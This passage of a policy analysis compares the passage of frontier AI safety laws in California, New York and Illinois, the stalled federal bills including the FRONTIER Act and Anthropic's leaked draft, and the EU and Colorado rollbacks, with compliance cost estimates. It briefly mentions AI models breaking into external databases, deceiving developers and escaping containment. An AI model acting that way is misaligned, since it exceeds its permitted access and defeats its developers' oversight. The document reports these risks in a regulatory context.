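Illinois, by contrast, added a duty by requiring yearly audits from 2028. The House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026, the Senate passed it almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The state can request the full report. Illinois also protects contractors who raise safety concerns, while California does not.

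The law is therefore stricter than the other two, but this makes little practical difference yet. It takes effect in January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the audits and the duty to have a framework start a year later. California has required a framework since January 2026. A large developer that complies with the California and New York laws will so have little more to do for Illinois until 2028, when the audit will be the main addition.

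NYU Stern reports that the technology lobby fought the bill hard, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the fight. OpenAI endorsed the bill and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country. Some opponents doubted that anyone could carry out the audits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected that no infrastructure for credible audits existed in Illinois or anywhere else. That objection is fair for 2026, but the delay to 2028 partly addresses it.

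### Lighter duties or something else?

The New York case is the best evidence that lighter duties mattered. The bill, the governor and the year stayed the same, and Hochul signed only once legislators had agreed to remove the release ban and cut the fines by 90 percent. Apart from the text, the main change between June and December was California's enactment of SB 53, which gave Hochul an existing, milder version to ask for, though she still had to prefer it to the original bill.

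The evidence from California supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In both states the legislature passed the strict version and the governor would not accept it. Of those who could block a bill, the governors were the least willing to accept strict rules, so their preferences limited how strict the law could be. Governors may worry more than legislators about losing employers, or companies may lobby hardest at the last stage where a bill can be blocked. Legislators can also vote for a strict bill more easily if they expect the governor to block it.

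Some duties seem to have mattered much more than others. Both the bill that Newsom vetoed and the one that Hochul had rewritten contained a release ban and fines of at least $10 million, and none of the three enacted laws contains either. There are too few cases to tell whether the ban or the fines did more to defeat the strict versions. California legislators also removed audits from SB 53 to placate opponents, but less than a year later Illinois adopted them almost unanimously. An audit duty clearly doesn't prevent a bill from passing, at least when it starts late and only checks whether a company does what it has promised.

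The difference in cost may explain this. An audit is a predictable expense, while a release ban could cost a developer far more, and the developer can't know in advance whether it will apply. If compliance costs helped to defeat SB 1047, it was probably because of large, unpredictable costs like these.

#### Narrower coverage

The later laws could also have passed because they cover fewer companies, though the difference is small. SB 1047 applied fully to a start-up that spent $100 million on one model, even if it had no revenue, while the later laws require little of such a company. SB 1047 also regulated the owners of large computing clusters. But its $100 million minimum would have excluded more and more models as computing got cheaper, and the later laws have no such minimum. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200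 by 2030.

SB 53 also covers the companies that opposed SB 1047 most prominently, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, so narrower coverage doesn't explain why any of them would have become less hostile. It may have mattered more to investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, who fund start-ups, and it certainly weakened the argument that the law would hurt small companies.

#### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. Its June 2025 report took no position on particular bills. It set out a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the recommendations into law.

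The report probably helped the bill pass in California. Newsom had asked for rules grounded in evidence, and vetoing a bill based on his own experts' advice would have been awkward. But the report's effect is hard to separate from that of lighter duties, because it also gave Wiener a reason to propose them. Separating the two would require a strict bill that followed the report or a mild one without it, and California had neither. The report is a weaker explanation for New York, where the legislature passed its strict version five days before the final report appeared and Hochul still insisted on changes.

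#### Companies that changed sides

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed Illinois's audit law in 2026. Anthropic negotiated amendments to SB 1047 and later openly supported SB 53. Such endorsements make it easier for a governor to sign a bill, because opponents can no longer claim that the whole industry objects. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", although Rinehart, who works at the same institute, had opposed the RAISE Act.

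Companies' positions depend partly on the duties, however, so they aren't a rival explanation to lighter duties. In 2026, OpenAI never had to decide whether it would accept SB 1047's release ban. By the time Illinois voted, OpenAI already had to comply with California's law and was due to come under New York's in January 2027, so another law with nearly the same definitions would cost it little. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework", which it calls "reverse federalism". A company that fears 50 different state laws has good reason to support the version it can accept, even if it would rather have none.

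Supporting a law can also put pressure on competitors. As Brookings observes, SB 53 holds competing developers to the same requirements, so a developer that was already meeting them voluntarily would gain.

#### Congress

State politicians often say that they had to act because Congress did not. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that, when he signed SB 315, Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling, "because many are captive to special interests". Inaction in Washington helps to explain why states considered such bills at all. But Congress had passed no frontier AI law in 2024 either, and Wiener complained about its "continuing paralysis" on the day SB 1047 was vetoed. Federal inaction could therefore explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed only if it came to matter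 more over time, for example because attempts to override state laws annoyed governors.

#### How much four bills can prove

New York and Illinois copied most of their definitions and duties from California, and Dunne (2026) interprets the three laws as an intentionally coordinated set, so they are not three independent successes for mild laws. Once one large state had a law that the industry could tolerate, the next two were easier to pass. Acting later helped Illinois in particular, because legislators there could add an audit to a system that companies had already begun to follow. A bill with the same audit might have struggled in 2024.

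There is also a selection problem, because most people know about the mild bills that passed but few count the ones that didn't. Leaving out the harshest duties doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. A 2025 frontier AI bill in Michigan, sponsored by Republican Sarah Lightner, left out SB 1047's shutdown duty, but Michigan was not among the three states with such a law when Illinois joined them a year later.

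Hochul probably would not have signed a bill without lighter duties, and Newsom quite likely would not have either. The expert report and Anthropic's support made signing easier for Newsom but might not have persuaded him to sign a bill with a release ban. In Illinois, the existence of two similar laws probably mattered more than the duties themselves.

### Has SB 53 worked so far?

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there seem to be no public figures yet on how many incidents companies have reported or how well they follow their own frameworks. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

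Companies show some signs of adapting. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states. This is evidence that the company takes the laws seriously, but publishing a framework is the easiest part of complying with them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still treated basic questions as open in November, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They consider the law a critical first step and want California to ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents.

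California may not learn enough about AI incidents under SB 53's current definitions. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model did something nobody had asked it to do and this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Legislators narrowed several of SB 53's categories to incidents in which somebody has been harmed. Ziosi and colleagues mention that AI models have already broken into external databases. Under SB 53, a break-in that injured no one would usually count only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The first yearly summary could therefore list very few incidents even if models have misbehaved often.

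## What has held up frontier AI bills in Congress?

Proposals in Congress range from requiring developers to publish a safety framework to requiring them to submit each model for government testing before release. None had become law by December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors of any still pending in early January 2027 will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers.

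The state bills mostly tested how strict a law a governor would accept. For a federal bill, Congress also has to decide whether to override existing state laws, and people in Washington have argued about that at least as much as about what to require of developers.

| Proposal | Costliest duties | State laws | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Government testing, and no release without taking part | Apparently untouched | Not enacted |
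| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Regular audits by licensed auditors | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | Draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Yearly audits, continuous outside assessment, emergency orders | Overrides rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Not enacted |
| Cantwell's framework (October 2026) | Federal testing | No override by a weak federal standard | Principles only |
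| Anthropic's draft (published October 2026) | Outside evaluation, court orders against dangerous models | Overrides much the same rules as the FRONTIER Act | Draft, with a revision promised |

### What developers would have to do

The strictest of the five is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not release the model, even as a free download, and would pay at least $1 million for each day it broke the rule.

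This is close to an approval rule, but the developer only has to take part in the tests, and these duties don't require the department to find the model safe. The cost would depend mostly on how long the tests took. If they delayed a release by a month, the developer in the earlier 30-day example would lose about $82 million. The fine looks less severe by comparison. The minimum fine would take less than 4 percent of the daily revenue from a model that earns $10 billion a year, though Biometric Update considers the fine high enough to hurt the largest companies.

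Another clause gives critics who worry about expanding rules more cause for concern. It would require the department to send Congress a plan within 360 days for permanent oversight, covering licensing among other things. The department would also have to develop options for government control, up to nationalisation, in case the tests showed signs that superintelligence was near. The testing programme itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

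Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan based their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on the state laws. It used the same $500 million revenue threshold as California and New York and required similar frameworks and incident reports. It also required audits by government-licensed organisations, which Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says would take place twice a year. The draft covered many other subjects, including education and research on AI's effects on jobs.

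In July the two sponsors put an updated version of the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A large developer would also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A very large developer would also have to give a licensed verifier access to its unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

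The tiers depend on spending as well as revenue. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The lower thresholds cover well-funded start-ups that the state laws mostly exempt. A company just above them might have $17 million in annual revenue and spend $333 million a year on AI. A $1 million audit would equal 6 percent of its annual revenue but only 0.3 percent of its annual AI spending. For a company at the top tier's threshold, the team of five full-time evaluators priced earlier at $3.75 million a year would equal about 0.1 percent of annual AI spending.

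The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers could cost far more. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. Under the earlier example's assumptions, in which a tenth of the delayed revenue never returns, a 90-day order against a $10 billion model would cost its developer about $247 million. But such orders should be rare. A company that expected one every hundred years would lose an average of about $2.5 million a year, less than it would pay the evaluators.

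Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for governing frontier AI in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She wants federal agencies, including the National Laboratories, to lead the testing of frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Nobody can estimate what this would cost developers until she says whether they would have to wait for the results.

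### Objections about cost

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the audits in the June draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, who said the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. Such exposure is harder to price than auditors' fees and could well cost companies more. But the draft's audits applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so few entrepreneurs in the usual sense would have faced them.

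The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had prepared for complaints about cost. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin stresses that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and spares smaller firms "unnecessary federal red tape".

Compliance costs also give companies a reason to want a federal law, since many in the industry would rather follow one national rule than a patchwork of state rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry if it overrides state law.

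Replacing today's state safety laws would save little, though. If each of the three laws cost a developer $283,000 a year, Rinehart's highest first-year estimate for the RAISE Act, and the work didn't overlap, they would cost $849,000 a year in total. That is less than a quarter of the cost of five full-time evaluators, so a very large developer would probably pay more under the FRONTIER Act than under the laws it replaced. If such a company supports the bill to save money, it must be hoping to avoid the cost of laws that other states might pass later.

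### Objections about preemption

The dispute over preemption is older than any of these bills. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei called it "too blunt", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it from a budget bill. That September Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a "light-touch" national framework that could override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

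President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he still needed Congress or the courts. By March 20, 2026, Commerce's review of state laws was overdue, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor's blog. The White House sent Congress recommendations for a federal law that day. Cantwell replied that she was "committed" to a federal standard (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). Her reply was the first sign that the two parties might negotiate.

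The Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but let states regulate how people use them. Its effect on state frontier safety laws was unclear. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law. Trahan's office said that the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption.

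Opposition came from both left and right. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had started advertising against it in Trahan's home state before she released the draft. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered with a "hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, said preemption was a "non-starter".

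Carson and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, both complained that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, meaning that states could no longer go further than federal law. People who want strict rules lose nothing from a weak federal law if states can still go further, but a weak law that stops states from doing so can leave them worse off than no law at all. They therefore have reason to fight a federal bill that they would have welcomed without the preemption clause.

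The sponsors responded in July by narrowing that clause. The FRONTIER Act overrides state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, rather than freezing all state laws about model development. It explicitly exempts laws that protect children and laws about how people use AI. The three-year limit may also be gone, since the sponsors' summary doesn't mention one, although in September Roll Call still described the bill as having it. Co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the draft.

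Judging by this revision, the sponsors probably thought that the bill's reach into state law was losing them more support than its demands on developers. Obernolte and Trahan cut back preemption but kept outside audits, licensed verifiers and fines of up to $1 million a day. The audits became yearly instead of twice-yearly, though the largest developers would also face continuous assessment. Legislators in California and New York, by contrast, cut duties and fines to win support.

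The change won some people over. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it relies on licensed verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. But some Democrats and safety advocates still disliked the bill in September because of preemption, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

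Dropping preemption altogether would lose other votes. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 35 senators will support a safety law only if it overrides state laws, 35 only if it doesn't, 20 either way, and 10 never. Either version would get 55 votes, five short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, even though 90 senators want a law. Cheaper duties would help only if they persuaded at least five of the ten senators who oppose any law.

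### Complaints that a bill was too weak

Some critics wanted the June draft to do more. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the bill would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, approved of the licensed auditors but thought the draft did too little to justify overriding the states.

Objections to preemption are often objections to a weak federal standard. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which implies that she might accept it alongside a strong one. Anthropic also says that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. For people who hold this view, extra duties make preemption easier to accept, so a stricter bill could win more votes on the left. It would not win Roy's vote, because he objects to preemption itself.

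#### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic unintentionally tested in public how weak a bill the safety movement would accept. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been sharing with congressional offices. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe as large as those the state laws address. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court first.

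Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act addresses this risk by allowing a verifier to lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice (bill text, LegiScan).

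Anthropic's draft was also rigid. It would override much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Only Congress could make the rules stricter. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

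Cimino replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that the thresholds for harm came from California law. He promised to revise the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He promised only further discussion of the blocking power, though he agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does.

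#### Would weaker emergency powers prevent abuse?

Cimino defended the court requirement mainly by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". An administration could use that power, or threaten to use it, against a company that had criticised the president. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of its Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 the same month, according to ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. The paper describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme.

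Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously, but he would still prefer a formal power that takes effect at once and that a company can quickly challenge in court, because the government already blocks models informally. He also points out that the government's only source of information from inside the company might be an evaluator the developer chose. Under Anthropic's draft, the court wouldn't have to defer to that evaluator or to the Commerce Department. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin notes that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

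The protection against abuse is also incomplete. Cimino says the draft would leave the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. A hostile administration could presumably still use those powers against a company, so the court requirement would mainly restrain officials who openly give safety as their reason.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue an order before a hearing, but the order expires, the developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify it, and a court can review it. If the order is mistaken, the developer is harmed while the case continues, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the public at risk during that time.

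A rough calculation favours letting officials act before a court rules. In the earlier example, a 45-day order costs the developer about $123 million. Suppose that when officials act in good faith, there is a 1 percent chance that the model would otherwise cause a $100 billion disaster before a court could stop it. An order issued in good faith then has an expected benefit of $1 billion, so the benefits of the power cover its costs if only one order in eight is issued in good faith. The calculation omits the damage that threats do to companies and to free speech, which may be the worst part of the abuse. It also assumes that courts are slow. If a judge could block a model within hours, the two designs would differ much less.

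### The president, the Speaker and the calendar

Most of these arguments were among people who wanted some federal law, but the president did not want one. In September 2026, after AI companies and their employees had warned of serious dangers, Trump called the issue a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, though none of the four bills and drafts above would impose one.

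Senate Republicans were more open to a law. Their leader, John Thune, said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Cruz was involved too. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft from Senate negotiators would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws. But senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

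Trump objected to Congress imposing restrictions, though his own administration had imposed some in June. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would replace an informal power that presidents can use as they like with one subject to deadlines and court review, which a president might dislike even if the bill cost developers nothing.

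Congress also had little time. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, just over three months before the elections. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the tight schedule and other priorities. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

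The calendar only partly excuses the delay, though, because party leaders largely decide what goes on it. Broadband Breakfast, the trade outlet that published Saxena's count, reported that same week that the House had passed a bill on how data centres affect energy costs. Hawley and Blumenthal had been waiting since 2025 and were still asking for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Trahan and other members also urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

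### How much does compliance cost explain?

Ordinary compliance costs, such as paperwork, testing and auditors' fees, probably explain little of the failure to pass a federal law. Even without them, the unions and Roy would have opposed preemption, Trump would have rejected action by Congress, and the schedule would have been just as tight. Anthropic's draft was easier on developers than the FRONTIER Act, and the visible result was more opposition from safety advocates. This supports the same conclusion, but only weakly, because the company shared the draft with only a few offices.

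The harm from delay matters more. Johnson's warning about losing to China was about how slower development would hurt the country, and some senators may have resisted a power to block releases for similar reasons. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the best evidence for this explanation. It seems to leave state laws alone and has been before Congress for more than a year, so neither preemption nor a lack of time easily explains its failure. Its testing requirement could delay every frontier release. Similarly, governors accepted reports and even audits in state bills, but not a ban on release.

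Public statements may also understate the role of cost. A company that finds a bill expensive can say so privately to a few party leaders, who then have their own reasons for not scheduling a vote. The sponsors also wrote the bills to cover very few companies, which left out many businesses that would otherwise have complained.

Opposition from the president and the Speaker was probably the largest obstacle in 2026, followed by preemption. Preemption divided supporters of a law more than any other issue, but even if they had agreed on it, they would have needed either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

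## Can a costly law pass and then be weakened?

A law can pass and still lose much of its content before anyone has to obey it. Colorado and the European Union both adopted broad AI laws in 2024. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, weeks before it would have taken effect. The EU kept its AI Act but postponed the largest group of duties by 12 to 16 months. In both places, the affected duties fall mainly on companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions such as hiring. There are many such companies, and few of them train frontier models.

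### The European dispute of 2023

In late 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to put binding duties on general-purpose models, but France, Germany and Italy resisted. Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* quotes a joint paper in which the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and rejected "un-tested norms". A code would have bound the companies that signed it, with no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications, not the technology.

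France, Germany and Italy based their case partly on cost. According to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), they wanted to spare companies excessive administration that could stifle innovation. France also had a promising AI developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, replied that the three countries were bowing to the technology industry's claims.

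Negotiators reached a compromise that December that gave the three governments only part of what they wanted. The duties on general-purpose models are binding, but developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The duties also began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could impose fines, which comes close to having no sanctions at first.

The Commission published the code in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the act. His complaint was more about legal exposure than hours of work. Meta is still bound by the act and must show in some other way that it complies.

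### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in early May 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council, where the national governments vote, followed on June 29. The changes took effect on July 27 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the first rules for high-risk systems would have started.

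High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or law enforcement, or built into products such as medical devices. The table shows the main changes. Most come from the Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished as *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own | Duties from August 2, 2026 | Duties from December 2, 2027 |
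| High-risk systems built into products | Duties from August 2, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2028 |
| Machinery | The act applies directly | Exempt, but the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules |
| Sexual deepfakes made without consent | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission had also proposed extending some of the lighter requirements for small companies, such as simpler technical documents, to 8,250 mid-sized ones. White & Case list eased requirements for certain businesses among the adopted changes. The package also made the act stricter by adding the deepfake ban.

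The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) projects modest savings from the AI changes, about €297 million to €433 million. The Commission's *Digital Package* gives a total of €5 billion for changes to AI, data and cybersecurity rules together, so the AI part would be 6 to 9 percent of it. Bonini's *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) attributes the whole €5 billion to the changes to the AI Act. It also reports that lighter duties for small and mid-sized companies alone would save at least €225 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's total for the AI changes, for which the Commission gives no period.

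All these figures describe the November proposal, not the law that passed. The Commission did no full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real options to compare. It therefore published an estimate of what companies would save, but not of what the public would lose by waiting up to 16 months longer for protection.

The duties on general-purpose models came through intact. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explain. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*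 (2026) lists the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. (The more than 180 signatories that it mentions belong to a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

So the EU ended up with nearly the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy had asked for in 2023. It enforces rules on the models but has postponed most of the rules on how people use those models.

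Even without amendments, developers may face little scrutiny under the EU AI Act if the EU AI Office can't hire enough people to enforce it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission expected the omnibus to give the office new tasks that would need 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could move from other work.

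### Colorado's law never took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people's jobs, housing, education or health care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The act also required risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

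Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law despite "reservations" (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Critics said it would impose significant costs on companies with employees or customers in the state, and many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business there (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). Nobody seems to have published a dollar estimate to support these warnings. Attempts to rewrite the law failed in 2025, but legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

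On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189 to replace the 2024 act. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad support from both parties. Its sponsors included Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies must still keep records and tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

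The replacement also limits developers' liability. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* contrasts the old joint and several liability, under which one company could have to pay for harm that several had caused, with a new rule that divides damages by fault. Developers are now liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract.

Colorado legislators removed the open-ended standard and kept the predictable paperwork, much as New York did when it amended the RAISE Act. But New York's governor and legislators had agreed on the changes by the time she signed the bill, while Colorado replaced its law two years after it was signed, before it took effect. The replacement should take effect on January 1, 2027, but a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

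### Why broad laws produce large totals

The total cost of a rule is the cost per company multiplied by the number of companies. A broad law can therefore look ruinous even if each company pays little.

The cost of complying with the AI Act depends heavily on whether companies already have a quality management system. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. For an illustrative 10,000 systems, the total would be €90 million to €145 million. But a company without a quality management system would first have to set one up, at the roughly €330,000 mentioned earlier. If 1,000 companies had to do this, it would add €330 million, more than twice the upper figure for all 10,000 systems.

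In 2024 California's privacy agency proposed rules that would, among other things, make businesses assess the risks of processing personal information and let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that each risk assessment would take the 120 hours, or $6,768, mentioned earlier. For automated decisions, they assumed a software developer would work four to six hours a day for 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, those 240 to 360 hours would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810.

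They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law would have to do this work, so they calculated three scenarios and used the average as their main estimate. The ranges for automated decisions follow from their figures for hours and wages.

| Share of businesses affected | Businesses | Risk assessments, first year | Automated decisions, first year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
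| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million | $286–429 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million | $572–858 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million | $1,145–1,717 million |
| Average of the three | | $207 million | $835 million |

Averaging the scenarios is the same as assuming that 58 percent of businesses are affected. If all businesses had to comply, both totals would be 71 percent higher, and their sum would be between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion instead of just over $1 billion.

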